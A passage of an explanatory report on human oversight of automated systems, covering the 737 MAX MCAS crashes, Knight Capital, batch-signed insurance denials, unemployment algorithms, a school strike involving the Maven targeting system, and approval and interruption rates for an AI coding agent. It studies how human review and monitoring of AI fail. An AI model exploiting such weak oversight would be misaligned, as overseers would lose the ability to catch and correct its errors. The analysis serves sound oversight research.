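The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem within one second and react within three more. On that basis, Boeing classed the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that a more serious rating would have led to a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed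 the design problems.

Boeing's simulator test of the assumption was too easy. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing made the simulated aircraft pitch down without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause this. The test pilots had one problem and clear signs of what it was. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which of several alarming signals to deal with first.

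Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds did not always hold, even in a simulator. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS, and who called the result "catastrophic". The committee accuses Boeing of withholding this from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that the four-second figure followed accepted FAA standards, so other aircraft may depend on similar assumptions.

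Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An automated system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Switches on the control wheel let the pilots bring the nose back up, but they only paused MCAS. If the sensor reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots fully countered every push except the last few. To stop MCAS for good, they needed a different pair of switches, which cut power to the motor it was using.

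The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about the switches that cut power to the motor adjusting the tail, which stopped the automated system MCAS from pushing the nose down. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to cut the power with these switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. When MCAS activated on 10 March 2019, the crew discussed the switches and apparently cut the power. But MCAS had already put the tail in a position that forced the nose down, and the pilots now had to correct this by turning a wheel by hand. The force of the air on the tail made the wheel hard to turn. They apparently restored the power to bring the nose up electrically, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

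In terms of the five steps, the Lion Air crew noticed that something was wrong but did not work out what it was. The Ethiopian crew found and used the right control, but using it did not put the aircraft in a safe state. The NTSB left the assessment of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. It recommended that manufacturers account for every alert a failure can set off, and that aircraft show pilots more clearly which action to take first.

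### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Staff at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, could not stop their own software in time, even though they had far longer to act than a pilot or driver would and no one's life was at risk. The US financial regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes what happened.

Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock market. In July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused program. On 1 August, incoming orders activated this program. It could no longer register that an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

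The first warnings came at about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system began sending emails to staff. The 97 emails mentioned the router and named the old program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

Senior employees then saw an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring screen gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

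Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They did not know which part of the system was at fault, and at one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This false override activated the old program on those servers too, and the losses accelerated.

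A disconnected router would have been a reasonable safe state. Customers would have had to wait, and Knight would still have owned shares it did not want, but it would have stopped accumulating more. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so ten minutes of diagnosis before disconnecting would have cost about $100 million. A standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards might have prevented most of the loss, even if nobody understood the fault.

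Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff checked that the firm's existing controls worked and concluded that it complied, but they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without reviewing its other systems. It already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

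### Why machines with a stop button still need guards

Engineers who build industrial machinery have a rule against relying on people in this way. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, classifies the stop button as a complementary measure. A manufacturer may add it to guards and other protective devices but may not use it to replace them. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, designers should first remove the hazard if they can, then protect people from what remains with guards or automatic devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions.

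A metal press can crush a hand in a fraction of a second, before anyone could reach the emergency stop button. A light curtain, a row of beams across the opening, stops the press as soon as a hand breaks a beam, without anyone having to notice. The emergency stop is for situations the guards do not cover, such as a jammed part, a person already trapped or a danger the designer did not foresee.

ISO 13850 also requires the emergency stop button to take priority over the machine's other functions and to keep the machine stopped until someone resets the button by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine. The designer also has to choose a safe way to stop, because some machines should lose power immediately while others need power to brake first. The Lion Air pilots had to use the switches on the 737 MAX's control wheel as an emergency stop, although the switches were not meant for that.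 They would not meet the requirement to keep the system stopped until it is reset, because MCAS could start again five seconds later.

In all three earlier cases, the company relied on people as a safeguard. MCAS took its readings from one of the aircraft's two sensors, and Boeing counted on the pilots to cope if that sensor was wrong. Knight had employees watch a screen, although an automatic limit could have blocked the orders. Ford relied on drivers to spot the stationary cars that its cruise control ignored.

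Ford's case is the most difficult because its sensors could not reliably tell a stopped car from a bridge, and a system that brakes for bridges is also dangerous. The technology may be improving. The NTSB notes that a new US standard for emergency braking covers situations like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

### The Lion Air flight that landed

Successful overrides seldom leave a detailed public record, but one did because the same aircraft crashed the next day as Flight 610. On 28 October 2018, a different crew flew the Boeing from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots kept bringing it back up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits an off-duty pilot in the spare seat behind them with recognising what was happening and telling them what to do. The captain cut the power to the motor, switched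 it on again, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew then adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely.

It took them three minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS, 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed.

| | Time | Information | State after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October | Stopped MCAS after 3 min 40 s | A third pilot recognised the problem | Aircraft could be flown by hand |
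| Lion Air 610, 29 October | Struggled with MCAS for over 6 min | Conflicting alerts, and no word of the earlier crew's solution | Never stopped MCAS |
| Ethiopian 302 | About 6 min in the air | Knew about the switches | Nose forced down, wheel hard to turn |
| Knight Capital | 45 min, after 90 min of unread emails | Saw the losses but not the source | Losses would have stopped growing |
| BlueCruise, San Antonio | Hazard in view for about 12 s | Driver looking at a screen, no alert | Slowing down or changing lane would have avoided the crash |

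The Lion Air crew that stopped MCAS had a third pilot who did not have to fly the aircraft. Time does not explain the different outcomes, because the crew that crashed struggled with MCAS for longer than the other crew needed to stop it. In the early experiments on simulated flights, people were also much better at detecting failures when monitoring was their only task. A third pilot might not have helped in San Antonio, where the emergency lasted 12 seconds.

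The first crew had also repeatedly brought the nose back up before cutting the power to stop MCAS, so the aircraft was easier to manage by hand. The Ethiopian crew cut the power while the tail was still forcing the nose down, which left them with an almost unmanageable aircraft. Both crews used the same switches, but only the first landed safely, so a test of a stop control should include stopping at a bad moment. These are only three flights, and the crews differed in other ways, including their experience and training.

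After landing in Jakarta, the captain wrote down the instrument warnings but did not mention that the crew had solved the problem by cutting power to the tail motor. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing about this fix.

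## Records of human approval in agencies, insurance, war and software

Accident files contain only failures, but the software that office staff use to approve decisions often logs every case. A typical log holds the system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the times the reviewer opened and closed the case. A manager can use it to work out how many cases each reviewer handles, how long each case takes and what share of outputs the reviewer overturns, but these figures don't measure whether the decisions were right.

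Very short review times are still informative. If a file takes two minutes to read and the reviewer closed it after two seconds, they did not read it. Long times are much less informative, since someone who kept a file open for ten minutes may have studied it or done something else. Averages can also mislead. A reviewer who scans a list of 50 cases for a minute and approves them all with one click has spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

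Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for changes over time. Attention may be fading if reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviewers spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. Another warning sign is when a reviewer stops asking for more information as the stakes rise. But reviewers get faster with experience, and those who know managers are timing them can leave files open for longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

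Organisations seldom publish such figures. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises companies and commentators who use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, and proposes surveying the people who work with these systems about how often they override the AI and how often they go along with it.

### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate is ambiguous even when the log is complete. Reviewers who overturn 1% of outputs may be working with an excellent system, or they may be approving almost everything without looking.

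| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs | 110 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs overturned | 99 | 90 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 1 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors among the 9,900 approved outputs | 11 | 910 |

The reviewers in office A catch 90% of the errors and those in office B catch 9%, but a manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell them apart. The missed errors are among the approved cases, which nobody has rechecked.

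An independent check can reveal it. An expert takes a random sample of 300 approved cases from each office and decides each case without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. On average, the expert will find about 28 errors in office B's sample and fewer than one in office A's.

A sample of 300 is enough to expose office B but not to prove that office A is excellent. Even if the expert finds no errors, as many as 1% of the approved cases, or 99, could plausibly be wrong. The reviewers would then have caught only half of the wrong outputs. Showing that they catch 90% would take a much larger sample. The expert also needs better evidence than the reviewers had, because rereading the same incomplete file may lead to the same mistake.

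Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because the people who appeal are not typical. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, the families of two patients allege that judges reverse about 90% of the denials they review on appeal, according to HealthExec. The Hospitalist, reporting on the same lawsuit, puts the share of policyholders who appeal at 0.2%. If both figures applied to the same 10,000 denials, 20 people would appeal and 18 would win, but it would remain unknown how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

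### Insurance denials signed in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a doctor must review the claim first. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled some of these reviews. Its software, PxDx, checked claims against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each test or procedure acceptable, and set aside any claims that did not match. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took ten seconds.

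According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at that rate, or about four years of full-time work at four minutes per claim. Spending four minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have kept about 60 doctors busy full time for the two months.

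Most of the claims were for a few hundred dollars, and former executives said that an ordinary review could cost as much. Before PxDx, Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many of these claims without looking at them. When the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would add 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

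Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the few who did. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and concluded the test had been necessary. Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that PxDx reviews do not stop anyone from receiving care because they take place after treatment. According to OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, Cigna added that PxDx gives its doctors more time for complex cases, and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they use in-network providers. InsuranceNewsNet's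 *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" in court.

The leaked records are strong evidence that the doctors did not consider each claim individually, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The records do not show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the creation of PxDx, said that it only identified claims the company was entitled to refuse. If he is right, the medical judgement was made when the list was written, and the signatures added little beyond a doctor's name on each letter. Testing his claim would require reviewing a random sample of the 300,000 files.

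Patients sued Cigna, whose insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. In March 2025, a federal judge rejected this reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

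The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. He also found that three of the six patients had not shown that PxDx was involved in their denials. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and witnesses were still testifying, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether Cigna did what the patients allege.

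### Unemployment offices in Michigan and Poland

Michigan is unusual because the state later reviewed its decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for fraud. When a claimant's account of their earnings did not match their employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer, MiDAS could decide by itself that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

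An early check of about 22,000 automatic findings put the error rate at 93%. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, a 2018 article by Robert Charette in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the fuller review. In that review, 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement.

Staff involvement may have prevented some false accusations, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. Nearly 10,000 people were wrongly found to have committed fraud after staff had handled their cases. A log that recorded only whether a human had taken part would have listed all these decisions as supervised. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and reversed the wrong ones. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

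Poland's job centres recorded overrides. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to a set of questions, and the group determined what help they could get. Officially, a clerk had the final say and could move someone to a different group. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, found that clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of the software's decisions. The foundation has pointed to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective as reasons.

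As with the two imaginary offices, the override rate alone does not prove that the clerks were inattentive. It might even understate their influence, because a clerk who disagreed with a result could have gone back and changed an answer, and the log would then show no override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the scheme the following year.

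### Quotas, penalties and second-hand evidence

Reviewers may approve too many recommendations because their employer gives them reasons to. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly table in which Cigna compared more than 70 of its doctors. These doctors were checking recommendations from nurses rather than from PxDx, but someone checking an AI's recommendations under the same rules would face the same pressure.

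Cigna gave each type of case a "handle time", which was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. It would not explain how it calculated a doctor's score. The reporters found that the following formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors:

score = (number of cases × handle time) / time worked

If the handle time is four minutes, a doctor who works 160 hours in a month must complete 2,400 cases to score 100%. A doctor who takes eight minutes per case scores 50%, however many mistakes they catch. Cigna told one doctor, Debby Day, to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. To reach 70% on cases with a four-minute handle time, she would have to finish each one in about 5.7 minutes.

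Day said she was slow because the files contained errors. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. Day also said that she had asked how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell her. The table therefore included the time she spent finding errors but not the benefit of finding them.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp denials. It described the handle time as an average rather than a limit, and said the table was mainly for planning how many doctors it needed. It also argued that pressure to work fast would not encourage denials, because approving a claim is quicker. Another former Cigna doctor disagreed, saying denials were faster because the nurses had already written the justification. If so, reviewers have a reason to accept a recommendation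 simply because disagreeing takes more work.

naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, set targets for how closely its case managers had to match its software's predictions. The company manages care for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. In a 2023 series for the medical news site STAT, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported that naviHealth expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023.

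The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm allowed ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for 101. A case manager who obtained five more days for one patient would have to cut four days from the other nine patients' stays. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One case manager, who had 27 patients on her list and 40 in a busy week, said she could not process everything properly.

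The case managers could recommend a longer stay, but naviHealth's doctors made the final decision. The doctors worked from files that the case managers had assembled, and in 2021 a supervisor told staff that one doctor was not necessarily reading everything in them. Nursing homes had more direct knowledge of the patients, but a training document included a reply for case managers to use if a nurse objected that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to defend the prediction by saying that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar ones, and then ask why this patient would be any different.

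UnitedHealth said that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees an incentive to do so. It said that doctors decide based on Medicare's rules, and that the 1% target was one of several measures. In March 2026, a judge in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth ordered it to hand over performance and pay records for case managers and medical directors, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). Those records could show whether employees lost money or their jobs for disagreeing with the algorithm.

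Public officials face similar pressures. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that relying on the software becomes reasonable for an official when time is short, managers set productivity targets and questioning an output takes effort. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors.

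Reviewers may also lose interest if they never learn whether their work matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors could decide how to do the work and found the load tolerable, but they disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The researchers' redesigned screen made the task more interesting but did not remove this uncertainty. The lecturer used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once during the study. A study of eight tutors cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that things other than quotas can wear reviewers down.

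### The strike on a school in Minab

A reviewer who depends on the system's information can work carefully and still approve a disastrous error. This may have happened in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, a Palantir targeting system with AI features, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

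Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

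Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours raises a serious question about the human review, but the rate alone doesn't show how carefully staff examined each target. A single officer approving the targets one after another would have had 86 seconds for each, which leaves no time to examine the evidence. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and staff may have examined many of the targets months before the war.

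"A human makes the final decision" could describe very different arrangements. An analyst might study recent images of each building and reject it as a target if children are going in and out. A commander might approve a list of targets that other people compiled long before. A pilot might release a weapon at coordinates shown on a screen. The pilot acts last but may have no way to find out that the building is a school.

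If the intelligence about the school was out of date, more time with the same file might not have saved the children. The reviewer would have needed a separate source, such as a new photograph or a call to someone who knew the area, and the authority to delay the strike while checking. The reports of ignored warnings suggest that someone may have noticed the problem before the attack, in which case the failure came at a later step.

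The public does not know who approved the school as a target, how long they spent on the decision or what information they saw. The military has not published how many proposed targets its staff rejected, and that number would be ambiguous without an independent check of the targets they approved. It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school or only handled information about a target that people had already chosen. Until these facts are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI made the error, passed on an old one or had nothing to do with it.

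### Approving or interrupting AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents give approvals all day, usually with much less at stake. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. That could reflect approval fatigue, but most requests are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too.

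Users can also let the agent work without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who have used the agent about 750 times, the figure is over 40%. This looks like declining oversight, but the experienced users also interrupt the agent more. They do so in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work that the agent does in response to one message.)

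Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This may be better oversight, because attention is limited. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, four of which could do lasting damage, and the user has ten minutes to supervise. Dividing the time equally gives each action three seconds. A user who reviews only the four dangerous actions can spend two and a half minutes on each.

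Faas and colleagues agree with Baum and Laux that routine approval is not oversight. On this view, a programmer supervises an agent by stepping in twice a day for good reasons, but not by clicking "yes" 200 times.

Selective interruption works only if the user can tell which actions are dangerous, is watching when they happen, and has enough time to intervene. A user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a document and restore the old version, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has just deleted the only copy. Actions that nobody can undo are therefore better suited to approval in advance.

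Mitchell and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. The developer would define in advance what the agent may do alone, and the agent would ask for approval only when an action needs human judgement. Software would check the other actions. The agent could also finish a self-contained task and present all the changes together. Cigna's doctors also signed batches, but reading one of fifty patients' claims does not help a doctor judge the next, while changes that belong to one task are easier to understand side by side.

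Anthropic's figures do not prove that people get better at supervising with practice. The users with hundreds of sessions may have been more skilled from the start, or may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. We should also expect some of the increase in interruptions, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, while one who lets it run has to interrupt it. Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

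Like an override rate of 1%, an interruption rate of 9% does not show whether users stepped in at the right times or how many errors they let through. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them, and giving users who miss them a break or more training. A company could also ask an expert to check a random sample of the turns that nobody interrupted.

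## Who is blamed: survey experiments and court cases

Approval logs record who signed a decision, but not whom people will blame if it does harm. Psychologists study blame by describing a fictional accident to volunteers and asking how responsible each party is. They can change one detail of the story and keep the rest the same. Elish could not do this with the press coverage behind the idea of the moral crumple zone. Court cases don't allow this kind of control either, but they show who went on trial or had to pay.

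### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked people about a car with a first driver who drives and a second who watches and steps in if needed. Either could be a person or a machine. In one story, both make a mistake. The first driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the second does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. In another, the first driver is on a safe course and the second wrongly swerves into the pedestrian.

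When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine, but when both made mistakes, they blamed the person more. The gap varied widely across the five studies.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the person, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
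| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last study has the largest and most representative sample. Based on it, Americans seem to blame both drivers heavily, and the person very slightly more.

A different comparison, from the second study, bears more directly on the crumple zone. When a machine drove alone and killed the pedestrian, it received an average blame rating of 75.6. When it made the same mistake with a human supervisor who failed to correct it, its rating was 59.5, about 16 points lower, even though the supervisor did nothing to reduce the harm.

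However, the supervisor in the story could have swerved and didn't, while Elish is concerned with people who have little control. Participants also did not consistently blame the driver who had the last chance to act. In the representative sample, it made no significant difference whether a driver was the first or the second. Other experiments point the other way. Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in the situations they tested, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

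### Blame for a nurse, a hospital and an AI

The experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) include the people who chose and set up the system among those who could be blamed. In the scenario, an AI that sorts hospital patients by urgency ranks a patient too low, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 people rated the responsibility of the nurse who operated the system, the IT staff who designed it, the hospital's board and the AI.

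Participants blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse had to approve each decision (in the loop) or only watched and could intervene (on the loop), although this distinction matters a great deal to engineers and lawyers. The nurse's rating differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations when nobody could intervene once the system was running.

The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In a good setup, the system responded to the considerations that people at the hospital thought morally important, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the setup was bad, although this explained only about 2% to 3% of the variation in those ratings. It made no significant difference to how much they blamed the nurse. This supports half of the crumple-zone idea, since the design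 failures did not excuse the person nearest the system. But the nurse did not shield the people higher up, who were blamed more when they had done their jobs badly.

Carrying out the final act may itself attract blame. In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to hack bank accounts and the person does it. The results fit earlier findings that people see whoever carries out an act as more of a cause than whoever proposes it. A reviewer who signs an AI's recommendation is in a similar position to the person in the experiment.

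Supervisors themselves may judge responsibility differently. The 274 participants in *Don't blame me* guided a drone through ten critical situations, and a support system left some of them only one of six possible actions. Those without a real choice felt they had done less to cause the crash. Yet they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible than other participants did, so they left some of the responsibility unassigned.

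A court has to decide who pays, and it cannot order an AI to pay because an AI is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in fictional cases, such as a scam in which criminals clone a voice to fake a kidnapping. At first, participants could divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share. The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear any fault and had them divide the fault again.

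Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. That range is too wide to show whether this happens in most cases. But a company that deploys an AI evidently does not take on all of the blame that people would have put on the AI.

### Doctors who disagree with an AI

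A doctor who can reject an AI's advice has to consider what a jury would think if the AI turned out to be right. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,334 US adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided against the radiologist, according to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company in the field. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, only half sided against the radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

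The radiologist may have had good reason to disagree. If 100 out of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90 of these and 5% of the healthy scans, then 495 of its 585 flags, or 85%, are false alarms. A radiologist has to reject most of the flags to do the job properly and will occasionally reject a correct one, which is the only decision jurors see.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can help the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's "nothing found" results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

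The order in which the radiologist works also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors. In one version, the AI flagged a scan and the radiologist then read it once and found no bleeding. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and also found no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

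In both versions, the radiologist rejected the AI's warning and the patient had the same outcome, so the extra reading reduced the blame without reducing the harm. In real hospitals, a second reading might catch some errors, but the experiments on judging first gave mixed results. A hospital could therefore adopt the practice because it protects staff in court, without ever finding out whether it makes patients safer.

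One of the researchers, quoted by Penn State Health News (2026), worries that radiologists will go along with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Legal scholars had the opposite fear, that a doctor who followed an AI's unusual advice would be in more legal danger because malpractice law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

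In the story, an AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | 1,202 US adults | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
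| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Different dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Different dose | Different dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Different dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Rejecting the AI's recommendation of the standard dose lowered a doctor's rating by 0.5 to 0.7 points, or roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. When the AI recommended a different dose, doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it.

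The table also shows that American participants rated the standard dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, and the different dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended that. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected doctors somewhat, whichever dose they gave.

These effects are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly found the doctor reasonable even after an override. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Still, across the experiments, rejecting an AI's advice could make a doctor look worse, and accepting it seldom did. This gives an unsure doctor a reason to accept the advice, making them less free to act, which is the third step of an override. Few doctors expect the manufacturer to take the whole risk. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected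 radiologists to be legally responsible for an AI's errors, and another 41% wanted to share the responsibility with the manufacturer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 72 km/h. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the system failed. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk.

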